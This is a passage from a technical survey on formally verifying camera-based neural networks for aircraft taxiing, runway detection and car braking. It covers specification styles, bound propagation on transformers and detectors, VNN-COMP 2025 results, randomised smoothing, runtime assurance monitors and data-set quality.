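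Movement is even harder to cover with a pixel neighbourhood. If a white line on black tarmac shifts sideways by one pixel, pixels at its edges change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. A neighbourhood that includes the shifted image must therefore have a radius of 1, and so it contains every possible image. Even a small neighbourhood can be too large. A distant aircraft may cover a few pixels and differ from the sky by only five grey levels. A radius of 8/255 then includes the same sky without the aircraft, and the system must give the same answer for both images to meet the specification.

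### Changes with a few physical parameters

Another option is to let the photograph change only as some physical cause would change it. Let T(x₀, p) be the image after a change with parameters p, such as an amount of brightening or an angle of rotation. The specification is

f(T(x₀, p)) = f(x₀) for every p in a stated range P.

Changing the brightness by b and the contrast by c turns an image x₀ into T(x₀, b, c) = (1 + c)x₀ + b. With c = 0 and b between 0 and 0.098, this gives exactly the harmless images in the example above, and the proof for the two-pixel detector takes one line because b cancels. The verifier ranges over only one or two parameters, instead of the 216,000 numbers in a 200 × 360 colour image. Because the formula is linear in b and c, an engineer can add it to the front of the network as an extra layer and use an existing verifier. Pixel values above 1 must be clipped, which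 a ReLU layer can also do, since min(v, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − v).

Other changes take more work. A blur of variable strength can be written as the mixture (1 − t)x₀ + tBx₀, which is linear in t, where B averages each pixel with its neighbours. Rotation is not linear in the angle, because each pixel of the rotated image takes its value from a point in the original whose coordinates involve the angle's sine and cosine. That point usually lies between four pixels, so the value is an average of theirs, with weights that change with the angle. A verifier can divide the range of angles into short intervals and bound the value of every pixel over each interval.

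Changes in camera position are harder still to specify because a photograph doesn't show what was hidden behind the objects in it. The verifier therefore needs a geometric model of the scene. Katz and colleagues cite two methods that verify camera-based controllers with such a model, but point out that complicated real scenes often have no exact mapping from state to image.

A proof of this kind covers changes that people can understand and discuss, but only those that T can express, and only for the chosen photographs. More sunlight, for instance, sharpens shadows and may make the camera shorten its exposure, so adding a constant to every pixel doesn't fully represent it.

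### Proofs over generated images

A generative model can supply new scenes as well as changes to old ones. If G produces an image from a state s and some extra numbers z, called latent variables, the specification becomes

f(G(s, z)) meets the requirement for state s, for every s in S and every z in Z.

Katz and colleagues developed this approach for a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. The state is the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ. A network estimates both from an image, and a fixed rule computes the steering angle, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

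The team collected 10,000 images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway in a flight simulator and reduced each to 8 × 16 grey pixels. They trained G as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from the training data. G has two latent variables, which mainly account for how much of a centre-line dash is visible. They also trained a smaller ReLU network to imitate G, because verifiers handle such networks better. They put this network in front of the controller, so the combined network has four inputs (p, θ and the two latent variables) instead of 128 pixels.

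The proof has four steps:

1. Divide the range of p and θ into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to bound the steering angle over every state in the cell and every allowed z.
3. From those bounds and the equations of motion, find all the cells the aircraft could occupy next.
4. Mark the cells that are off the runway, then mark every cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked one, until no new marks appear.

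Any unmarked cell is safe. The controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from any starting position on it, provided the heading error is reasonably small. The marked cells on the runway are those where the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards. A related calculation showed that an aircraft starting within 10 metres of the centre line and within 10 degrees of the right heading reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

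These proofs cover only images that G can produce. One of Katz and colleagues' simplified generators, for example, produced only images from between the centre-line dashes, so a proof using it would have been correct but would have ignored the dashes. To detect such gaps, they used a verifier to find the distance from each training image to the nearest image G can produce. In the worst case for the generator they kept, the nearest image differed by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. This check compares G only with the data they collected, and they left other weather and times of day to future work.

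Cai, Fan and Bak also used GANs in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), but for a harder problem, in which a car must brake before it reaches a stationary obstacle. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With greyscale images, their method left 38% of the cells undecided.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) used the same generator to decide all 10,000 cells, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. Most of these failures reflect the car's limited braking rather than a poor controller. The modelled car slows by at most 7.93 metres per second squared, so from about 32% of the starting states, even full braking would come too late.

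Akinwande and colleagues also improve G. A GAN's latent variables have no direct physical meaning, so an engineer can't tell which conditions a proof for "every z between −0.8 and 0.8" covers. Akinwande and colleagues instead use physical quantities, such as lighting, as latent variables, each with a stated range. These variables scale and shift whole channels of the image, (1 + γ(z))h + β(z), much like the brightness and contrast formula above. Cofer asked in 2023 whether measures of completeness for training data could move from "pixel space" to "scenario space", and Akinwande and colleagues make a similar move for proofs.

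The new G scored 0.823 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical, on colour images outside its training set, compared with 0.489 for the GAN it replaced. Using the new G, the team proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498. Nearly all of the remaining 1,825 were still unanalysed. The images were 32 × 32 pixels and came from a driving simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects G to a real camera.

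The proof also allows lighting to change freely every twentieth of a second, so it covers flickering that would never occur on a real street. The proof is still sound, but it could make a safe cell look unsafe.

### Leaving the images out of the proof

Sometimes the requirement is that the aircraft stays on the taxiway, and the network's outputs matter only because the controller acts on them. A proof can then focus on the controller and the aircraft, and replace the camera and network with a summary of how they behave.

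Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. It has 24 layers and takes full colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. The researchers replaced the camera and network with a probabilistic abstraction,

α(s, e) = the probability that the network reports e when the true state is s.

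They estimated α by counting errors on 11,108 images. The counts for heading were as follows.

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

When the aircraft is heading straight, for example, the network outputs "left" with probability 2,139/7,035, or 0.304. Combining these probabilities with a simple model of the controller and aircraft gives a Markov chain, a system that moves between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities. The safety question is how likely the chain is to reach an error state, in which the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the centre line or more than 35 degrees off course.

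The published model is simple enough to follow by hand for two decisions. The aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight. Because of errors in the estimates, the controller needlessly turns right with probability 0.27. The aircraft is then right of centre and heading right, and another right turn would exceed the 35-degree limit. The controller orders one with probability 0.037, mostly when the network outputs "centred, heading left". The chance of exceeding the limit by the second decision is therefore 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%. A probabilistic model checker does the same calculation over all possible paths. It took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps, and the size of the network doesn't affect the calculation.

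This calculation is exact for the chain, but the chain depends on the data. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are independent samples from the distribution of images the aircraft will encounter, and that this distribution doesn't change. The chain also draws a new error at each step, regardless of earlier errors, but glare that causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next.

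Zeros in the table are also risky. None of the 2,101 images with a left heading produced the report "right", so the model gives that error a probability of 0, whereas the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.14%. The team calculated confidence intervals, but ignored transitions absent from the data and got no further than four steps within a two-hour limit.

The same assumption of independence affects an added safeguard, which checks the network's internal values and rejects suspicious images. The system then takes another image. About 82% of the images passed, and heading accuracy on those was 76%, compared with 70% overall. In the model, the system gives up after ten rejections in a row. This would happen about three times in a hundred million if each image were independent, but a smear on the lens could cause all ten rejections.

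Lighting shows how much an average can hide. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. Heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones. They built an abstraction for each and calculated the chance of an error over two periods of 20 steps, with at least a 90% chance that the aircraft starts centred and straight:

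| Lighting in the two periods | Worst-case probability of an error |
| --- | --- |
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| One abstraction for all images | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Watson and colleagues also proved a rule for lighting that changes unpredictably. Suppose that whenever the aircraft's starting distribution meets some condition, each kind of period causes an error with probability at most ε and, if no error occurs, ends with a distribution that meets the same condition. Then the chance of an error over k periods, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 1%, this bound reaches 63% after 100 periods.

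Assume-guarantee reasoning uses a contract instead of probabilities. It separates the controller and aircraft from the camera and network. If the controller and aircraft are safe whenever the estimates satisfy a contract A, and the camera and network always produce estimates that satisfy A, the whole system is safe. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed this method for systems with neural networks.

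Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, showed how to compute A automatically for TaxiNet. Their algorithm starts from the error states and works backwards to find every estimate that would lead there. The resulting contract allows all other estimates, so it is no stricter than safety requires. For example, if the aircraft is at least 2.7 metres right of the centre line and heading more than 11.66 degrees to the right, the contract allows three reports:

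- near the centre, heading right
- right of centre, heading roughly straight
- right of centre, heading right.

Two of these are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left. This requirement is much easier to meet than "estimate the state correctly", and engineers can test a network against it using labelled images.

The researchers considered it infeasible to prove that the camera and TaxiNet satisfy the contract, since that would again require a model of every possible image. They suggested enforcing the contract during operation instead, with a monitor that checks the estimates. In simulation, the probability that the monitor would detect a violation approached 1 as runs got longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. The aircraft in the model therefore stays safe but eventually has to stop.

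### Requirements written in words

None of these specifications mentions what makes a runway a runway. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, designed a language that comes closer. A typical formula is

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears,

which means that whenever the classifier answers "truck", the concept "wheels" is more strongly present than "ears". They suggest that such a formula can also serve as an explanation of the answer.

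To give the formula a mathematical meaning, they used CLIP, a vision-language model that turns images and captions into vectors (lists of numbers). CLIP's training makes an image's vector point in nearly the same direction as the vector of a matching caption. The vector q for "wheels" is the average of the vectors of several captions that mention wheels. The strength of a concept in an image is the cosine of the angle between the concept's vector q and the image's vector z.

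The network under test was a different one, a ResNet18 classifier with ten classes. It has its own internal vector w for each image, so the researchers learned a linear map, z = Mw + d, from its vectors to CLIP's. The length of z cancels when two cosines are compared, and "wheels > ears" becomes

z · (q_wheels/|q_wheels| − q_ears/|q_ears|) > 0.

The inequality and the classifier's last layer are both linear in w, so a solver can search for a w that produces the answer "truck" but violates the inequality. Each search took at most a few seconds.

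The search needs limits on w, and setting them has the same difficulty as the original problem. Most arrays of pixels aren't meaningful images, and Mangal and colleagues note that nobody knows how to describe the realistic ones mathematically. They instead used a box, limiting each of the 512 numbers in w to the range between its smallest and largest values among the images that the classifier had labelled "truck". A new photograph of a truck may produce a vector outside the box, and the box may contain vectors that no photograph produces.

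The words are only as reliable as the map and CLIP. To test them, the team wrote 522 comparisons that should hold, such as "metallic" scoring higher than "tail" for trucks, and counted how often they held on test images. The rates for trucks were consistently high except in comparisons involving "text". They then verified only comparisons that had held on more than 95% of the training images.

In one failure, CLIP correctly classified a photograph of a plane, but ResNet18 classified it as a ship. When the team mapped ResNet18's vector into CLIP's space, the result was also "ship". The concept strengths therefore describe what the classifier has encoded, so a proof that "wheels" is stronger than "ears" doesn't establish that the photograph contains wheels.

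CLIP's concept of "wheels" also may not match what people mean by the word. *If CLIP Could Talk* (2024) cites an earlier finding that vision-language models often don't base a concept on visual attributes such as colour and shape, and adds that models differ in which attributes they prioritise.

### Assumptions about images and the world

Each approach needs a further claim before its proof applies to a real camera.

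| Specification | What the proof covers | What must also be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel neighbourhood | Every image within δ of a labelled photograph | Images in service lie that close to one of the photographs |
| Parametrised change | Labelled photographs under stated changes | Images in service differ from the photographs only in those ways |
| Generative model | Every image G produces from the stated ranges | G can produce whatever the camera can, for the same state |
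| Probabilistic abstraction | Every path of the system, with measured error rates | Errors in service have the measured rates and the dependence the model assumes |
| Contract | Every sequence of estimates that the contract allows | The estimates satisfy the contract, or a monitor intervenes in time |
| Concepts | Every internal vector in a box | Images in service give vectors in the box, and the concept vectors match the words |

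For the first three rows, the claim is that C(s) lies inside the set the proof covers. Nobody can prove this without a definition of C(s), which is missing. Pixel neighbourhoods almost certainly don't contain C(s), because a new photograph nearly always differs from every old one by more than 8/255 at some pixel. They are still useful against small deliberate changes to known images.

For a generative model, the evidence that it covers real images has to be statistical. Suppose that 10,000 new, independent images all lie within some distance r of an image that G can produce, and that the proof also tolerates disturbances of size r. The 3/n rule then gives 95% confidence that at most 3 in 10,000 future images fall outside the proof. At 20 images per second, that could still be about one every three minutes, though many of those would probably do no harm.

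The contract with a monitor makes no assumption about images, but in the TaxiNet study it relies on a simplified model of how the aircraft moves. The monitor has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can safely reach. The modelled aircraft responds to each command in exactly one way, so the monitor can track the aircraft's position from the commands alone. A real aircraft also drifts in a crosswind, so the monitor would need another way to find its position.

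## Proving properties of large vision networks

Verifying a small network against a settled specification can be routine. In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) checked an Airbus network that predicts stresses in an aircraft structure. It has 216 inputs, two hidden layers of 165 neurons and 81 outputs. They tested whether every output stayed within set limits when the inputs varied by up to 5% around each of 1,000 test points. A search for counterexamples refuted the property at 442 points, bound propagation proved it at 554, and a complete solver proved it at the remaining 4. The 1,000 checks took 17 seconds in total.

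The team then checked a version of the same network trained for 500 passes over the data instead of 2. Bound propagation left 23 points unresolved this time, and the solver took 307 seconds on them instead of 4 seconds. The two networks were the same size, so the difficulty of verification also depends on the weights.

Vision networks are harder to verify because they have thousands of inputs or more and many more layers, and they often contain operations that verifiers handle badly.

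### How bounds loosen from layer to layer

Suppose a neuron adds up m inputs, each multiplied by a weight of size 0.01, and each input can change by 1/255 (one grey level). The sum can then change by up to 0.01m/255, which is 0.008 for 216 inputs and 5.9 for the 150,528 inputs of VGG16, a well-known image classifier. The effect is smaller in real networks, because neurons with many inputs tend to have smaller weights and a convolutional neuron takes input from only a small patch. But neurons deeper in the network depend on most of the image. Splitting the input ranges doesn't help when there are so many inputs.

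Loose bounds get looser as a network gets deeper. For example, a network might take two numbers u and v, each in [−1, 1]. Its first layer computes s = u + v and d = u − v, and its second computes (s + d)/2 and (s − d)/2, which equal u and v. Interval bound propagation puts s and d in [−2, 2], and then puts both outputs in [−2, 2] as well, which is twice as wide as their true range. After ten such pairs of layers, the intervals are 1,024 times as wide as the true range.

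Writing each value as a formula in the inputs removes this error, but only for layers without activation functions. A ReLU is undecided if its input could be either positive or negative, and a linear bound on an undecided ReLU always leaves a gap. If the input lies in [−w, w], the straight-line upper bound is too high by w/2 at zero. Wider ranges leave more ReLUs undecided and increase the error from each, which widens the ranges in the next layer.

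Branch and bound can remove these errors, but 40 undecided ReLUs already give about a trillion combinations of cases. A good verifier rules out most of them early, which it can't do if loose bounds leave nearly every case unresolved.

### Attention, softmax and overlapping boxes

Many vision networks are now transformers. They divide an image into patches and use attention layers to combine information from different patches. An attention layer computes scores z₁, …, zₙ for the patches and converts them into weights with the softmax function,

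pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

It then uses these weights to average the patches' values.

Softmax is hard to bound tightly because each numerator also appears in the denominator. With two scores, z₁ and z₂, each in [0, 1], the numerator exp(z₁) lies in [1, 2.72] and the denominator exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) lies in [2, 5.44]. Dividing these intervals puts the weight p₁ between 0.18 and 1.36, although a weight can't exceed 1. Rewriting the formula as p₁ = 1/(1 + exp(z₂ − z₁)) gives the true range, 0.27 to 0.73.

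The averaging step loses information again. If both patches have the value 10, their average is 10 whatever the weights are, because the weights add up to 1. Interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent and puts the average between 5.4 and 14.6. In a real transformer, the values also depend on the image, so the verifier must bound products of two uncertain quantities, whereas an ordinary ReLU network only multiplies uncertain quantities by constants.

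Object detectors add a different difficulty because they use non-maximum suppression to remove duplicate boxes. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes, each with a confidence score. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. The result depends on the order of the scores. If one box scores between 0.88 and 0.92 and another between 0.87 and 0.91, either could rank first, so the verifier must account for both orders. Ten boxes with overlapping score ranges can have up to 3.6 million possible orders.

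### Proving that a detected box stays in place

Detection specifications usually measure how well a predicted box matches the true one using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Engineers often require an IoU of at least 0.5.

Let the true box be [0, 10] × [0, 10], and suppose a verifier has shown that each of the four predicted coordinates is off by at most 1. Naive interval arithmetic then bounds each part of the formula separately:

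- The predicted box has an area of at most 12 × 12 = 144.
- The intersection has an area of at least 8 × 8 = 64.
- The union has an area of at most 100 + 144 − 64 = 180.
- The IoU is therefore at least 64/180, or about 0.36.

This doesn't prove the requirement. The calculation takes its intersection from the smallest possible box, [1, 9] × [1, 9], and its area from the largest, [−1, 11] × [−1, 11], but no single box has both.

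The exact minimum IoU is easy to find because, as long as the boxes overlap, moving any edge of the predicted box away from its true position lowers the IoU. The worst case therefore has every coordinate at one end of its range, which leaves 16 boxes to check. The smallest box gives 64/100 = 0.64, the largest gives 100/144 = 0.69, and a box shifted diagonally by 1 gives 81/119 = 0.68. All other combinations give more than 0.64, so the minimum is 0.64 and the requirement of 0.5 holds.

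Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA developed both calculations in *Verification for Object Detection* (2024). Their method uses an existing verifier to bound the four coordinates, then bounds the IoU. They tested it on a small convolutional network that finds the runway in synthetic images of Reykjavík's domestic airport. The images measure 256 × 256 pixels and show the runway from 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles away. The table gives the share of images for which the method proved an IoU of at least 0.5, using coordinate bounds from CROWN, a linear bound propagation method.

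| Change to the image | Naive IoU bound | Exact IoU bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise of 0.0004 in every pixel | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise of 0.0008 in every pixel | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness change of 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness change of 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast change of 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast change of 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

The exact calculation adds almost nothing to the running time, because bounding the coordinates takes far longer. It also can't compensate for poor coordinate bounds. When the bounds came from plain interval propagation, the method couldn't prove any box stable.

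The changes are tiny, however. If pixels run from 0 to 1, one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image is 0.0039, so noise of 0.0008 is about a fifth of a grey level, too small for the image to record. The brightness results are more useful, since 0.008 is about two grey levels, but passing clouds can change brightness far more than that.

Distant runways were the hardest because the same pixel error lowers the IoU more when the runway looks small. If the true box is a square with sides of s pixels and each predicted coordinate is off by at most 1 pixel, the lowest possible IoU is ((s − 2)/s)². That gives 0.85 for a side of 26 pixels but 0.44 for a side of 6. Cohen and colleagues found this pattern along an approach, where the guaranteed IoU fell to 0.34 in one of the distant images. They point out that nobody has yet settled from what distance a detector should be stable, or which IoU to require.

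Their network proposes one box and has no non-maximum suppression. They left that step, and standard detectors such as YOLO, to future work. *COMMIT* (2024) does a similar calculation for three-dimensional boxes in systems that combine several sensors. It divides a lower bound on the shared volume by an upper bound on the combined volume. This is sound but can lose precision in the same way as the naive calculation above.

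### Segmentation, and chains of networks

A segmentation network labels every pixel, so a 256 × 256 image involves 65,536 classification problems. The specification can require all pixels to keep their labels, or only a stated share of them.

The published radii can be extremely small. In a landing system proposed by Daedalean, a detector finds the runway, the system crops the image around it, and a second network locates the runway's four corners. Cohen and colleagues compare their detector with a segmentation network that Kouvaros and colleagues studied for the second task. The detector was provably stable on all images under noise of 2 × 10⁻⁴, while the segmentation network achieved this only under noise of 10⁻⁸.

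Cohen and colleagues suggest, as a "naive combination", that the whole chain tolerates the smaller of the two values. This doesn't follow from the two proofs alone. Noise can move the detected box slightly, which moves the crop, and shifting an image by one pixel changes many pixel values by far more than 10⁻⁸. A proof for the chain would have to cover every crop the detector could produce.

### What the verification competition shows

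The annual verification competition gives the best comparison of how far these methods scale. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for each benchmark. The table shows how the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, performed on image networks. The rules cap each benchmark at six hours in total, and the entries marked "average" are that cap divided by the number of instances.

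| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Time limit per instance | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Reduced YOLOv2 detector | Not stated | 8,112 | At most 5 min (average) | 61 | 0 | 11 |
| CCTSDB YOLO detector | 100,000 | 2 | At most 9 min (average) | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 100 | 29 | 71 |
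| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG16 classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | At most 20 min (average) | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 8 min | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | At most 1 h (average) | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The winner settled every VGG16 instance, partly because some specifications change only a single pixel, but it did not settle over a third of the transformer instances, even though those networks are about 2,000 times smaller. The CCTSDB detector was easy because only two of its inputs vary. For the Collins and traffic sign networks, all the results were counterexamples, and finding a counterexample is usually much easier than proving that none exists.

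The transformer benchmark allows each pixel of a small colour photograph to change by 1/255. To make the networks provable, its designers gave them only two or three layers. They also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity computed from the current image, with batch normalisation, which uses fixed constants after training. The networks classify only about 60% of images correctly. ViT-Base, a common vision transformer, has about 86 million parameters, over a thousand times as many as these networks. However, the designers removed most of the easy instances, so the 62.5% of instances that the tool solved understates the share it would solve on ordinary photographs.

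In the YOLOv2 benchmark, the network proposes five boxes in each of 13 × 13 cells, or 845 in total. An instance counts as proved if at least one box always detects the original object with enough confidence. This criterion avoids non-maximum suppression, but it also allows false boxes elsewhere in the image, one of which could suppress the correct box in a complete detector.

Another tool, NNV, scored higher on this benchmark, with 71 of 72 instances. That figure should be read with caution because one of NNV's methods, conformal prediction, gives only probabilistic guarantees, and Kaulen and colleagues don't state which method it used here. NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19. When the organisers allowed a small rounding tolerance in checking counterexamples, they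 counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong.

Participation in the competition grew more than its difficulty did in 2026. In 2025, fewer than half of the teams voted to include the transformer, YOLOv2, VGG16 and traffic sign benchmarks in the main track. Ladner and colleagues list all four in the 2026 main track, and the number of ranked tools rose from 7 to 13 that year. Vibecheck, which came second, combines known methods, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. But the transformers, the 1/255 radius and the 100-second limit stayed the same, and neither year had a segmentation benchmark.

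### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing scales to large networks because it never looks inside them. It starts with any classifier f and builds a new one, g. To classify an image x, g adds random noise to every pixel, runs f on many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. The noise η is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is largest.

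Let p₁ be the probability of the most common class and p₂ that of the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that g gives the same answer for every image within distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

of x. (Noémie Cohen led the work on object detection.) The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

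The proof works by finding the worst possible f. Suppose f classifies a share p₁ of the noisy copies of x as "runway", and an attacker moves x by a distance r, which shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. Among all classifiers with the same p₁, the one whose "runway" share drops the most has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its share drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r < σΦ⁻¹(p₁). This bound on r is the formula above with p₂ = 1 − p₁. Every other classifier with the same p₁, however large or complicated, keeps at least as large a share.

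The guarantee is probabilistic because engineers cannot compute p₁ exactly for a large network and must estimate it by sampling. With σ = 0.25 and 1,000 noisy copies that all give "runway", they can be 99.9% confident that p₁ is at least 0.001^(1/1000), or 0.993, which gives R = 0.62. Even if 100,000 copies all give "runway", R rises only to 0.95. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that sampling produced too high a bound on p₁, making the claimed radius too large. If the radius is correct, the guarantee covers every change of that size.

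The theorem also guarantees only the behavior of g, not that of the original network f, so the system must run g in service to benefit from it. At 20 images per second, 1,000 copies of each image require 20,000 network runs per second. Using fewer copies reduces the computation but makes the vote in service more likely to differ from the true g(x).

The noise can also hide the object the system is meant to detect. A standard deviation of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels. The distant aircraft in the previous section differs from the sky by only five grey levels and disappears in this noise, so g may be provably stable yet fail to detect the aircraft. Less noise preserves the aircraft but reduces R in proportion.

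Large images weaken the guarantee too. If each of an image's n values changes by δ, the image moves a distance of δ√n. A radius of 0.62 therefore allows every value in a 32 × 32 colour image to change by 2.8 grey levels, but only by 0.4 in a 224 × 224 one. Even so, the method was applied to full-size networks as early as 2019, when Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reported an ImageNet classifier that was both correct and certified within a radius of 0.5 on 49% of test images.

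For a detector, the median can replace the vote. The detector runs on many noisy copies of the image, and the median of each box coordinate becomes the output. Chiang and colleagues applied this idea to object detection in 2020. If the image changes by at most r, each new median lies between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) quantiles of the original coordinates, which are roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles when r = σ. This gives a range for each coordinate, and the calculation with 16 boxes turns those ranges into a bound on IoU.

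The conformal prediction method in NNV gives a weaker guarantee. It samples changes to the image and computes bounds that contain the output, with a stated probability, for a new change sampled the same way. This suits random sensor noise, but it doesn't rule out a rare harmful change, which is what an attacker would look for.

### Can vision reach the highest assurance levels?

Aviation assigns each function an assurance level according to the harm its failure could cause, up to level A for catastrophic failures. In 2023, Cofer judged that complex networks could not yet meet the objectives for the most critical functions. He named size and requirements as the obstacles for vision.

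Some of the results since then count against the argument from size. α,β-CROWN settled every instance for a network with 138 million parameters. Cohen and colleagues proved a property of a runway detector's bounding boxes, not just of a class label. The work on generated images, described in the previous section, went further and proved that a whole control loop stays safe for thousands of starting states. An optimist could add that a level A function can use an imperfect network as long as the system stays safe when the network is wrong.

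Large gaps remain. The runway detector tolerates only a fraction of a grey level of noise, the transformers with proofs are very small by current standards, and the detection proofs leave out non-maximum suppression. Faster verifiers won't supply the missing requirements. Smoothing handles larger networks, but a certificate with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error is far from the one in a billion expected in aviation for catastrophic failures.

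Cofer's judgement therefore still holds for a vision network on its own. The optimist's last point is stronger, because the proof would no longer be about the network.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance lets a complex, unverified component operate only while a simpler monitor can confirm that the system is safe. Otherwise, a switch passes control to a fallback that engineers have verified by conventional means. Cofer includes an architecture of this kind, based on the aviation standard ASTM F3269-17, among his tools for trustworthy machine learning.

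The central proof holds whatever the network does. Engineers define a recoverable set R of states from which the fallback can always keep the system safe. The monitor lets the network act for the next short period only if every action the network could take would leave the system in R. Suppose the system starts in R. If the network acts, the system is still in R at the end of the period. If the fallback acts, the system stays safe by the definition of R. By induction the system is always safe, even if the network is defective or malicious.

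A simple example is a car approaching a stationary obstacle. The fallback brakes at 7.93 metres per second squared, the limit for the simulated car in the previous section. At speed v, the car needs v²/(2 × 7.93) metres to stop, or 25.2 metres at 20 metres per second. Suppose the monitor acts every twentieth of a second and the network can accelerate the car by at most 3 metres per second squared. In that time the car could travel 1.0 metre and reach 20.15 metres per second, from which it needs 25.6 metres to stop. The monitor therefore lets the network drive only if the obstacle is at least 26.6 metres away. The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic and is the same for a larger network.

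The theorem's premises are all about the physical world. If a wet road halves the braking force, the car needs 50.4 metres to stop and the theorem no longer applies, so engineers must assume a cautious value for the braking force. The monitor also needs a measurement of the distance. If its sensor can overstate the distance by 2 metres, adding 2 metres to the threshold restores the proof. But if the measurement comes from the same camera network, the proof depends on the network it was meant to do without.

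Cofer's collision avoidance demonstration did not have this dependence, because the intruding aircraft broadcast its position by radio. The monitor could predict both aircraft's paths without interpreting an image. The demonstrations covered different encounter geometries and a moving storm cell. In one of them, the system replanned to extend the period over which it could assess the paths. This matters because a path that is safe for the next minute can still end in a position with no safe way out, and the induction works only if each approved path ends in R.

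Visual landing is harder to protect because the monitor must detect when the camera system has calculated the wrong position for the runway. If it does, the aircraft can usually climb away and try again. An independent source, such as satellite navigation, can catch large errors, but one accurate enough to catch every dangerous error might be good enough to land the aircraft without the camera.

A monitor that checks whether an image looks unfamiliar needs no second source, but it gives only statistical evidence. The chance of an undetected error is

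P(network wrong) × P(monitor misses it, given that the network is wrong).

If each probability is one in a thousand, the product is one in a million. But the second probability must be measured on inputs the network gets wrong, and those may also be the hardest for the monitor. If fog causes half of the network's errors and the monitor misses all of those, the product is at least one in two thousand.

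A stricter monitor misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms. A proof of safety doesn't limit false alarms, since a monitor that never lets the network act also satisfies the theorem. Engineers therefore have to measure how often the fallback takes over. Few airlines would want a landing system whose fallback takes over on one approach in twenty, even if the aircraft is safe.

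## Data quality as something to be proved

Engineers use data to measure how often a network errs and how often a fallback takes over, and most local robustness proofs cover boxes around recorded data points. Proofs about the data would therefore strengthen much of the other evidence. Some properties are easy to prove, because a data set is a finite table and a program can check every entry. Others depend on how the table relates to the world, so they can't be proved by examining the table alone.

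### Five qualities of a data set

EASA calls a data set complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operational design domain (ODD), and leaves developers to define "sufficiently" in their data requirements. It calls a data set representative if its key characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the inputs in service. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) compares these definitions with an ISO standard that defines completeness as having a value for every expected attribute. It finds the EASA and ISO definitions compatible, but they lead to different checks. For example, a table with no missing values passes the ISO check, but fails EASA's if the ODD includes night flights and the table has none.

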